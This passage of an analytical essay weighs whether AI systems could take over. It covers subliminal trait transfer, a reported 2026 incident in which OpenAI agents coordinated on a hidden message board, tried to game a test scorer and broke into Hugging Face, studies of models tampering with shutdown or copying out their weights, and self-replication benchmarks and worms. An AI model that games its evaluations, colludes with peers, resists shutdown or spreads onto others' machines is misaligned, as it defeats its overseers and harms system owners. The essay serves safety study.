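AI doesn't yet have an independent lineage. Anthropic has described a future in which AI systems design their own successors, but said it has no "good intuitions" for what that would be like, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Traits that pass from model to model

An independent lineage also has to pass on its loyalties. Spanish parents and priests did this deliberately, but models can apparently do it unintentionally, through text that seems unrelated to those loyalties.

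Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except plain number sequences, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time, and the trained copy more than 60 per cent. In another experiment, a model that gave harmful answers wrote the lists. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the model they trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions nearly 10 per cent of the time.

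The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not start from the same weights. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount ΔT, which makes it love owls. Let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔT. Training the student to imitate the teacher changes the student's weights by ΔS = ηJᵀJΔT, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Then

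ΔT · ΔS = η|JΔT|² ≥ 0

The left-hand side is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. It can't be negative, so a small step of imitation on any subject never moves the student's weights against the teacher's change, and usually moves them in broadly the same direction. If the two models had started from different weights, their tables J would differ and the result would no longer hold. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for a single small step, but real training takes many steps, so they also needed experiments.

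A misaligned model that wrote training data for its successor could therefore pass on its goals even if staff read every line and found nothing wrong. But this works only within a model family. A trait would not pass from Claude to a GPT model, or reliably to a new generation trained from fresh random weights. Developers who suspected a problem could stop the goals being passed on by training the successor from scratch.

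### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on whether copies would work together comes from the July 2026 tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

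OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

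METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they got by cheating. They hoped to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

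The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they expected the results to be useful to everyone on the message board and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website, counts at least 20 agents that questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating, and three that considered warning people, though none did.

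The agents divided up the work. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. It had the same task but a much larger budget, and it sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own results. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one agent reasoned, "We should obey collective". Andrew Hall, who works at Anthropic, called this "rational sacrifice".

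"Loyalty" may be too strong a word, because the agents did more for one another when they had little to lose. A recruiter told one agent that it would lose nothing by volunteering, since the agents believed the scorer would fail it anyway. Another agent proposed that others plant a script to report on the scorer after they had finished, at some risk to their own results. When its own turn came, it decided that the risk was too high and deleted its script.

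Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended their runs. The attack had mostly died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents had organised a workforce of hundreds in three days but had no way to keep it running.

Skills passed from one group of agents to the next without any retraining. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and new agents had set up two more by the end of 8 July. After 13 July another group found the main board and adopted a way of signing messages that the previous group had developed. The habit of looking for other agents may have come from training, since OpenAI said that its agents had been using such boards in training since May.

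*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes another case, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a nearly disused German-language wiki. The agents had a timed research task and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write anyway and shared their answers. The analysis is preliminary, and its authors could not see the agents' reasoning.

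### Would copies stay loyal to one another?

Two copies with identical weights can still have conflicting goals. According to an old story, Francis I of France said he and Charles V agreed perfectly because both wanted Milan. Each of OpenAI's agents was trying to pass its own test. They could cooperate because one agent's success didn't hurt the others' chances, and because a trick that worked for one would work for all. If two copies were competing for the same chips, one's gain would be the other's loss.

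In his post, Karnofsky assumed that AIs would cooperate against people. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful systems might break up their alliance. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but he thought cooperation reasonably likely if developers made all the systems by very similar methods, because the systems would then probably resemble one another more than they resembled people.

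The Hugging Face attack gives him some support, because it involved more than one model. In a summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased OpenAI model and roughly 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, but both are OpenAI models.

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct kind of loyalty in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They put models from several companies in invented situations where another model faced shutdown, and told each one only about its past dealings with that model. Some tampered with the shutdown or gave false answers to prevent it. Gemini 3 Flash tampered with it about 15 per cent of the time when the other model had been uncooperative, and almost always when the other model had been helpful. That looks more like returning a favour than loyalty to one's own kind. Because the situations were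 staged, the models may also have been imitating the many stories in their training data in which friends rescue each other.

Some of what would help copies trust one another would also help people infiltrate them. On OpenAI's message board an agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature proved that two messages had the same author, but not that the author was an agent. An investigator could have chosen a name, signed his messages and asked about the plans.

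Charles V had to guess which of Gonzalo Pizarro's captains would accept a pardon, but a developer that has a model's weights can test a copy in thousands of invented situations to find out what makes it give up a plot. Whatever makes one copy give up will probably work on most of the others, so a conspiracy of copies might be hard to split but collapse all at once. The tests work less well if the model can tell them from real situations.

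Developers also take a risk by relying on AI to monitor AI. Software checks every action that agents take on Anthropic's internal platform, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week, and people see about 50 of them. According to Mother Jones, the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to hand most of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but does not expect that to remain true.

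### Whether an AI needs motives of its own

The Deep Dish's post argues that a language model can only reflect what people want from it. People who agree could say that none of this amounts to loyalty.

The attack on Hugging Face makes that less reassuring. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack. The agents had been given the goal of passing a test, and that goal and whatever persistence they had learned in training were enough for hundreds of them to break into another company. The conquistadors had also learned from others what was worth fighting for. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, suggests that the systems were trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful for that. If so, an AI could do serious harm without a survival instinct or any dislike of people.

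The sceptics still have a point about takeover, because the goal behind the attack ended with the test. Nothing in the report suggests that the agents wanted to control Hugging Face for its own sake, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. Holding power for years would take goals that outlast a single run and that many copies share, and the evidence that training produces such goals is much weaker. On her blog, Cotra described the incident as feeling "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. That seems a reasonable judgement of the agents' ability to organise, but the incident is much weaker evidence about what they would want if they won. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other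 circumstances.

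## Self-replication on other people's machines

The models behind the attack on Hugging Face ran on compute that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them without first having to find them. Stopping an AI that could self-replicate, meaning set up running copies of itself on other machines without human help, would be much harder. By October 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models did this. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) distinguishes such break-ins from self-replication and classes a full escape as still hypothetical.

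### What an escaped model would have to do

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests four abilities that a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining its weights, getting itself running on new machines, finding the money or compute for more copies, and persisting on those machines outside human control. The researchers wrote 20 families of tasks and ran them in sealed environments, mostly with simulated banks and cloud companies.

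| Ability | Example of a task | How models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server past its security | Beat simple security, struggled with realistic defences |
| Running on new machines | Set up a copy that can then do the same again | Weak |
| Obtaining money or compute | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check with a fake ID | Good with cloud websites and cryptocurrency; failed the identity check |
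| Persisting | Build software to control a network of machines | Weak, especially at deployments that had to last |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

score = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

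so a model reaches 50 per cent on a task when p is only about 6.7 per cent. That is a fair measure for a step that an AI could retry unnoticed. It is too generous for a step like stealing weights, where the first failure might set off an alarm. In the paper on *RepliBench*, the researchers judged that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving fast.

The pattern was the same in the third quarter of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The top five models were best at getting compute and money, and worse at installing themselves and persisting. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that overall scores on the institute's tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The institute never saw a model try to replicate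 spontaneously. It also warns that a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, because the tests take each step separately. The tests are more useful for showing that a model can't replicate.

### Taking the weights, or doing without them

An open-weight model can skip the first stage, because anyone can download its weights. A closed model would have to get its weights past its developer's security, and the weights of the strongest models are very large files.

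Some models have tried to copy themselves when researchers set up the situation. In an experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model had the chance, it copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a comparison group. This is evidence of what a particular threat can provoke, and it doesn't conflict with the institute's finding that models don't do this unprompted.

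An agent might also spread without copying any model weights. *Personality self replicators* points out that agents built with OpenClaw, software for running long-lived AI assistants, consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files plus whatever model they call. The files can be copied almost instantly, and moving them doesn't trigger the alarms that guard weights. But if the agent keeps calling a commercial model, it still depends on the company that serves the model, and every copy stops when that company closes the accounts.

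### Breaking into servers

In over 1,000 runs, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions. The Qwen models installed copies of themselves, while the Claude and GPT models, which can't reach their own weights, installed Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese open-weight model.

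| Model | Working copies, out of all runs | Success rate when the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 59 | 33% |

Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, but its refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often get round them by describing the task differently. Most models were much better at breaking into a machine than at setting up a copy on it.

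The researchers also checked whether a copy could make the next one. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, and its copies went on to machines in Finland and then India. Each target had a different flaw, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. Most attempts with the larger Qwen model failed, and its success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first target to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. At those rates, a chain with one try at each target would reach the end about once in a thousand times (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06).

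The targets were easy to break into, each with one deliberate flaw and no defences. A successful break-in also gave the agent the login details it needed, which real websites rarely expose. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack. They think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, badly defended servers with large enough GPUs, which they did not test. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environment to "soft jelly". He expects a company with even moderate monitoring to notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network after every break-in. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade thinks the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

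Palisade's projection of how fast AI could replicate depends heavily on the supply of targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Palisade's simulator uses the measured speeds and success rates, assumes unlimited weak targets, and projects 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Opus, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the 13,000 figure an upper limit. Reaching it would take 13,000 unguarded servers with expensive GPUs. Also, the copies Opus made in the experiment were copies of Qwen, which was worse at the task.

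### A worm that thinks on its victims' chips

Most computers have no large GPU. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that can run on them anyway. The worm runs an open-weight model on captured machines that have a GPU, and its copies on weaker machines send their queries to that model. The paper leaves out the details that would help an attacker.

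They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and put a running copy on 20.4, producing about five generations of copies. An older worm such as WannaCry, which spread in 2017, carried fixed attacks, so patching the flaws it used could stop it. The Toronto worm worked out an attack for each machine. After reading published advisories, it also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to break into machines through flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

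Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Most failures happened because the model wrote faulty code, but other copies could keep trying. The researchers had also written tools that did much of the copying.

The main experiment did not test whether the worm could run on stolen compute, which is what matters most here. The researchers had only 30 GPUs, so every copy used a model running on a shared pool of them. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a captured GPU machine and started a new copy there in 22 of 32 attempts. Every machine in the network had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran security software. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* adds that other scientists had not yet reviewed the work. David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part, called it a "wake-up call".

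### Paying the bill

Agents could also earn money to rent compute instead of stealing it, a possibility central to METR's 2024 analysis. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate threat. METR found no decisive barrier to a large rogue population, which it thought might match the labour of thousands or even millions of human workers. The agents could make money through email fraud, posing as a manager or supplier to persuade a company to send them money. With 5 per cent of that market, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy chips through shell companies and spread them over many hidden sites.

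Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B, which comes to about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Each $100 million would therefore rent roughly 6,000 to 11,000 GPUs for a year, and each GPU can serve several copies at once. That income could plausibly support thousands of workers, but millions would require far more income or much cheaper copies.

Researchers at METR disagreed about how much priority developers should give to testing for self-replication. One reason to doubt that it deserves priority is that human criminals can use the same models for the same frauds, and they have bank accounts and passports. AI companies have also become less concerned about replication as a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards and no longer does, and OpenAI has moved it to a category that does not hold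 up releases.

Some agents have already found ways to make money without being asked. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent from a team linked to Alibaba that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. Mining requires chips and electricity, so it is most profitable when someone else pays for both.

### Fifteen television boxes

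Persistence was the weakest ability in the institute's tests, and it might be easiest on cheap household devices, because hardly anyone monitors them. In October 2026 two researchers at Anthropic, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, published experiments on this. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split an open-weight model from Google across them, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

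Zhou and Freeman then tested copying on eight simulated devices that asked for no password. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, installed a smaller model on all eight in four trials out of five and on seven in the other. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* notes that GLM-5.2 was not installing itself, so no model small enough for such devices had yet spread by itself. Zhou and Freeman called their result an upper bound on success in the real world. They expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if past progress continued. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that they did not show replication through commercial data centres.

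How fast such a population grew would depend on whether copies spread faster than people removed them. In the simplest model,

dI/dt = (b − c)I

- I is the number of running copies.
- b is the number of new copies that each one makes per day.
- c is the fraction of copies that people remove per day.

The population grows only if b is greater than c. Anthropic cited Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that first appeared in 2016, as a precedent for c. When an internet provider cut infected customers off from the rest of the internet, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers it did not notify. These figures imply that c was about 0.18 a day with quarantine and 0.10 without.

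Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the larger of two small models took 71 to 150 hours just to get a model running on a new device. If each copy makes one new copy every 150 hours, b is 0.16 and quarantine would slowly wipe out the population. At 71 hours, b is 0.34 and the population would double every four or five days despite quarantine. Anthropic guessed at a faster doubling time of about a day at first, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Quarantine at Mirai's rate would lengthen that to only about 32 hours.

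Both values of c may be too high for an AI. Restarting a device wipes Mirai from its memory, which helps explain why so many infections vanished without anyone's help. A model saved to storage would survive a restart. But a model split over 15 boxes would stop if an owner unplugged one of them, unless another box took over the missing part.

The copies could also learn. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running in 45 per cent of its first attempts on unfamiliar hardware. Later generations, which read notes left by earlier ones, succeeded in 61 to 84 per cent. The weights had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the notes.

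### Base or parasite

Guan and colleagues call their worm's use of its victims' computers parasitic, and the word fits all of these cases. Other people bought the machines, pay for the electricity and replace what breaks. If they stopped maintaining and powering the machines, the copies would stop running.

Self-replication still affects premise 2 of the objection, which says that the people an AI would confront control whatever it needs in order to run. If the model runs only in its developer's data centre, those people are a few executives, but if it replicates, they could be a million households and small firms that don't know they are hosting anything. These hosts have as much physical power over their machines as OpenAI has over its own, but they would have to find out, believe it and act, in many countries at once. An AI that spread this way would not need anybody's consent, whereas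 Cortés needed the consent of the sailors who brought his gunpowder.

It would gain little computing power in return. Anthropic compared its television boxes with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them similar boxes. A network that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, but Centrum.cz puts their combined compute at no more than about 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs, enough to fill five ordinary AI servers. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, renting them would cost roughly $1 million a year. Anthropic's internal agents have far better hardware and far stronger models.

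A rogue AI could do much more on servers with large GPUs, whether it hacked them or rented them with stolen money. But there are fewer of these servers, their owners watch the bills, and cloud companies can close accounts. An AI could therefore do least on the machines where it could hide most easily. Better software would weaken this trade-off, since smaller models keep getting more capable, and Anthropic's researchers expect many agents eventually to run on hardware that people don't control. They suggested that the first might be a slow "digital slime mold", according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

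Dependence on other people's machines also limits the harm an AI can do to their owners. A television box, unlike a data centre, has no backup power and stops as soon as the grid fails. An AI that ran on household devices would therefore lose most of its copies in the kind of open conflict for which Cortés needed Cuba. It could steal, spy, disrupt and wait, but it would have to avoid wrecking the economy that powered its devices.

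People who worry about takeover can answer that AIs living as parasites on other people's machines need not stay that way. The Catalan Company lived by plunder before it had a country of its own. A hidden population of AIs could earn money, hire people who did not know whom they were working for, and move onto better machines until it had something like Karnofsky's AI headquarters.

That is possible, but more time would not obviously help the AI. The escaped copies would fall behind newer models, which defenders could use to look for them. Notes passed between copies would at best make up part of the difference.

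The copies might also stop pursuing the plan they escaped with. Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its own code when an attack or a copying attempt failed. In a large population that changes as it spreads, the versions that copy themselves fastest become the most common, whatever their original purpose. A copy that used its scarce compute to prepare a takeover would be outnumbered by the descendants of one that used all of it to spread. Such a population would have the independent lineage that none of the Iberian commanders needed, but it might no longer pursue conquest.

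## Automated industry as a base

If AI systems had their own industry, their machines would mine the ore, run the power stations and make the next generation of chips. The people they confronted would no longer control the hardware and supplies the AIs needed, so premise 2 of the objection would be false.

Cotra proposed her self-sufficient AI population as a milestone to forecast in January 2026, when people were arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived. She thought that term was too vague. Her milestone, AIs that could keep multiplying if every human died, requires equipment as well as ability. A company could therefore own a model able to run a power station and still have no self-sufficient population, because people ran the power stations and nobody had built the robots to replace them.

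Cotra thinks that once AIs can do all the work, chipmakers and AI companies will race to hand it over to them. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

### Repair, power, mines, chips and robots

To keep running, the AIs would need robots to repair and eventually replace buildings, power stations and the grid. To grow, they could start by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects those improvements to run out. They would then have to run the whole chip supply chain, starting with the quartz mines, and build power stations and buildings for the chips. They would also have to build more robots and the machines that make them. Over a longer period, they would need new materials as old sources ran out, and protection against heat and pollution from their own factories and against solar storms, which can damage power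 grids.

Much of the supply chain for AI already needs little human labour. Mining companies run driverless trucks, and overhead carriers move wafers around chip factories. People mostly do the irregular work, such as fixing a machine that has stopped. Nobody seems to have counted how many people the whole chain needs. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the AI population of 2026. She would like somebody to map every step and track how the number shrinks.

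### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She writes that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AIs could probably go on living and growing for centuries. Lee puts the chance of a self-sufficient population within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. They agree on much of what such a population would need, but disagree about how close each part is to being achieved.

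Lee's doubt that robots will soon have good enough hands seems to be the weakest of his reasons. The human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, whereas dancing, which looks harder, is fairly easy for a robot. Cotra suspects that robots are limited by their intelligence rather than their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, supports her in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Lee himself allowed that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs.

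His point about repair is stronger. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. A robot population can grow only if each robot does more work in its lifetime than it takes to build another one. Suppose building one takes 1,000 hours of robot labour, including the robots' share of mining and making parts. A robot that works around the clock has to last six weeks to replace itself. One that wears out after a week does only 168 hours of work, so a population of such robots would shrink however many there were at the start.

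Lee also expects scaling up to be slow, with 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. His example is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. Six years earlier he had written that they seemed about to be everywhere. They still weren't, although he knew of no technical breakthrough they lacked.

He also thinks the AIs might not know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he said, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the industry's engineers never wrote down much of their knowledge. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AIs on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error, though badly at first.

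The remaining question is who would pay. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating a chip factory would be far more lucrative than delivering lunches. Lee asked whether a factory would run much faster without its workers. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories, since TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected. Binder's arithmetic also supports her. If a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces one worker at $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. But this assumes the robot can do the job, which Lee doubts.

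Lee's best argument is that when a specialised machine can do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hiring someone for the rest is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. The remaining tasks are also scattered. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

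Past automation looks more like Lee's account. Once a machine does 99 per cent of a job, a company saves little by replacing the last worker, so profit-seeking could stop before industry can run without people. Unlike its owners, an AI that wanted to do without people would have a reason to pay for the last step. But it would have to spend the owners' money on robots that made little commercial sense, and somebody might notice.

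### Closure

Engineers who design self-copying factories measure closure, the share of its own parts and materials that an industrial system can make. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) divides the requirement for closure into matter, energy and information. A factory that makes all its own parts but takes instructions from outside has closure in matter but not in information.

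Suppose a system has a total mass of T tonnes and can make a share c of that mass. It has to import the remaining (1 − c)T, so if M is the mass of the imports, then

T = M/(1 − c)

With 100 tonnes of imports:

| Closure | Machines that the imports support |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 2,500 tonnes |
| 99% | 10,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 100,000 tonnes |

Studies of manufacturing in space estimate that a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own mass, a share called closure. Engineers sometimes call the rest "vitamin parts", because the factory must get them from outside, as people must get vitamin C. For a lunar factory, 96 per cent closure would be a great success, since a rocket would have to carry only a twenty-fifth of the mass.

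Microchips usually top the list of "vitamin parts", the components a self-replicating factory has to import. Freitas and Merkle cite the engineer George Friedman's observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips, a ratio they put at about 35,000 to 1. A lunar factory would do better to import its chips, because they weigh so little. An AI population would do better to make its own, because the AIs run on them. An automated industry could make 99.9 per cent of its own parts by mass and still be unable to make the chips needed to run one more AI.

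A single missing part also limits the whole system, however little it weighs. If each robot needs ten chips that the robots can't make, a warehouse of ten million chips can supply a million robots. A population of 10,000 robots that doubled every year would use up that stock in under seven years. Twice as many chips would last only one more year, because the robots would build as many in that year as in all the years before. Once the chips ran out, the robots could only salvage them from broken machines, and their numbers would fall. Norse Greenland had the same problem with iron and ship timber.

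### NASA's self-copying factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 1980 NASA workshop's study of what full closure would take. In one design, a 100-ton "seed" factory would land on the Moon and grow using only lunar soil and sunlight. In another, each factory would build three complete copies of itself and then switch to making useful products. After three generations there would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories.

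The team wanted to do this in four stages. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from parts that people supplied, and the copy would have to do the same. Second, it would also assemble other products. Third, it would get only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make the parts for its copies and for the machines that made those parts. Fourth, it would start from soil and ore. The team expected each of the last two stages to be much harder than the ones before it. Nobody has yet built a system that completes the third.

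Freitas and Merkle summarise the tests in that study as three questions: whether the factory can make every kind of part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. A factory can pass the first test but fail the third. The team calculated that a lunar factory could in principle produce all 84 chemical elements that industry commonly uses. But some are so rare on the Moon that the factory would have to process enormous amounts of soil and would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. The practical solution was to design the factory to use fewer elements.

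Filling a gap can also open new ones. If the factory lacks a machine for making ball bearings, the designers can add one, but some of its parts may need yet another machine. The team described a procedure that repeats this step until no gaps remain. Friedman argued that it must be possible to finish, because US factories as a whole make more factories. Critics answered that those factories include people, and factories don't make people. Freitas and Merkle reply that an economy that makes all its own equipment counts as self-replicating, whoever controls it.

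That reply is fair for a NASA engineer, who would be happy to have people in the control room, but it doesn't help a hostile AI. Freitas and Merkle say that Ford's River Rouge plant, outside Detroit, came close to full closure in making cars, using ore, coal and limestone from Ford's own mines and quarries. But the plant employed about 100,000 people at its peak, and it didn't build copies of itself.

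### Ten doublings

Robots could replace those workers only if there were enough of them. Ten doublings multiply a population by about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so 10,000 robots would become about ten million. That would take five years if the population doubled every six months, seven and a half years if it doubled every nine months, and ten years if it doubled every year.

Ten million robots running around the clock would work as many hours as 42 million people on a 40-hour week. That is in the range of Cotra's guess about how many people AI systems need now, although the robots would have to match people at every task and never stop for repairs.

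Humanoid robot production is growing fast, but from a very low base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust the trend, because most of these robots can't do much useful work and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing.

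They also looked at what would limit production if robots suddenly became useful. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If all the world's suitable reducers went into humanoids, manufacturers could make about 500,000 robots a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West. The table shows their estimates of production if demand surges at the end of 2027.

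| Humanoid robots a year | |
|---|---|
| Made in 2025 | About 16,000 |
| Limit set by the present supply of reducers | About 500,000 |
| Clearly achievable by the end of 2030 | 1.5–3 million |
| Plausible by then, with aggressive expansion | 5–10 million |
| Possible only if things go unusually well | More than 15 million |

Others expect much faster growth. *Once robots can do physical jobs* estimates that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. The car industry already handles enough material by weight, since the world makes about 90 million cars a year and a car weighs as much as 15 or 20 humanoids. But a billion robots would need at least 20 billion reducers, and Denain and Rivière put current production of the three main types at about 17 million a year. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (the powered units that move a joint) in each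 hand, and Denain and Rivière think such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Lee thinks the robots need better hands, but adding them would slow the growth in numbers that Cotra's argument requires.

Still, Lee and Cotra are closer on scale than they sound. Going from 10,000 robots to Lee's 100 million takes about 13 doublings, and going to a billion takes about 17. For that to happen in the 10 to 20 years he allows, the number of robots would have to double every 7 to 18 months. Denain and Rivière find that historical surges in demand, such as wartime tank production, would imply doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot. Lee and Cotra therefore disagree mostly about when a robot worth copying will exist, and the production figures provide little evidence about that.

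### An economy that builds its own workers

Counting robots leaves out the rest of industry, which would have to grow along with them. To estimate how fast it could all grow together, Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used in aluminium smelting. He replaced the human labour in each industry with robots and computer chips, then calculated the system's maximum growth rate. In his model, output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

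Real economies grow much more slowly than Binder's because people currently consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. If factories could also make workers, owners could reinvest nearly everything. With half of output reinvested, Binder's economy would double every 20 months.

A later part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, allows for effects such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. A sector's growth is limited by its payback time τ, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself. A sector with a stock of equipment K can add at most K/τ a year, so the stock can't double in less than τ ln 2.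 A sector with a two-year payback would need at least 17 months to double, and it would hold back everything that depended on it.

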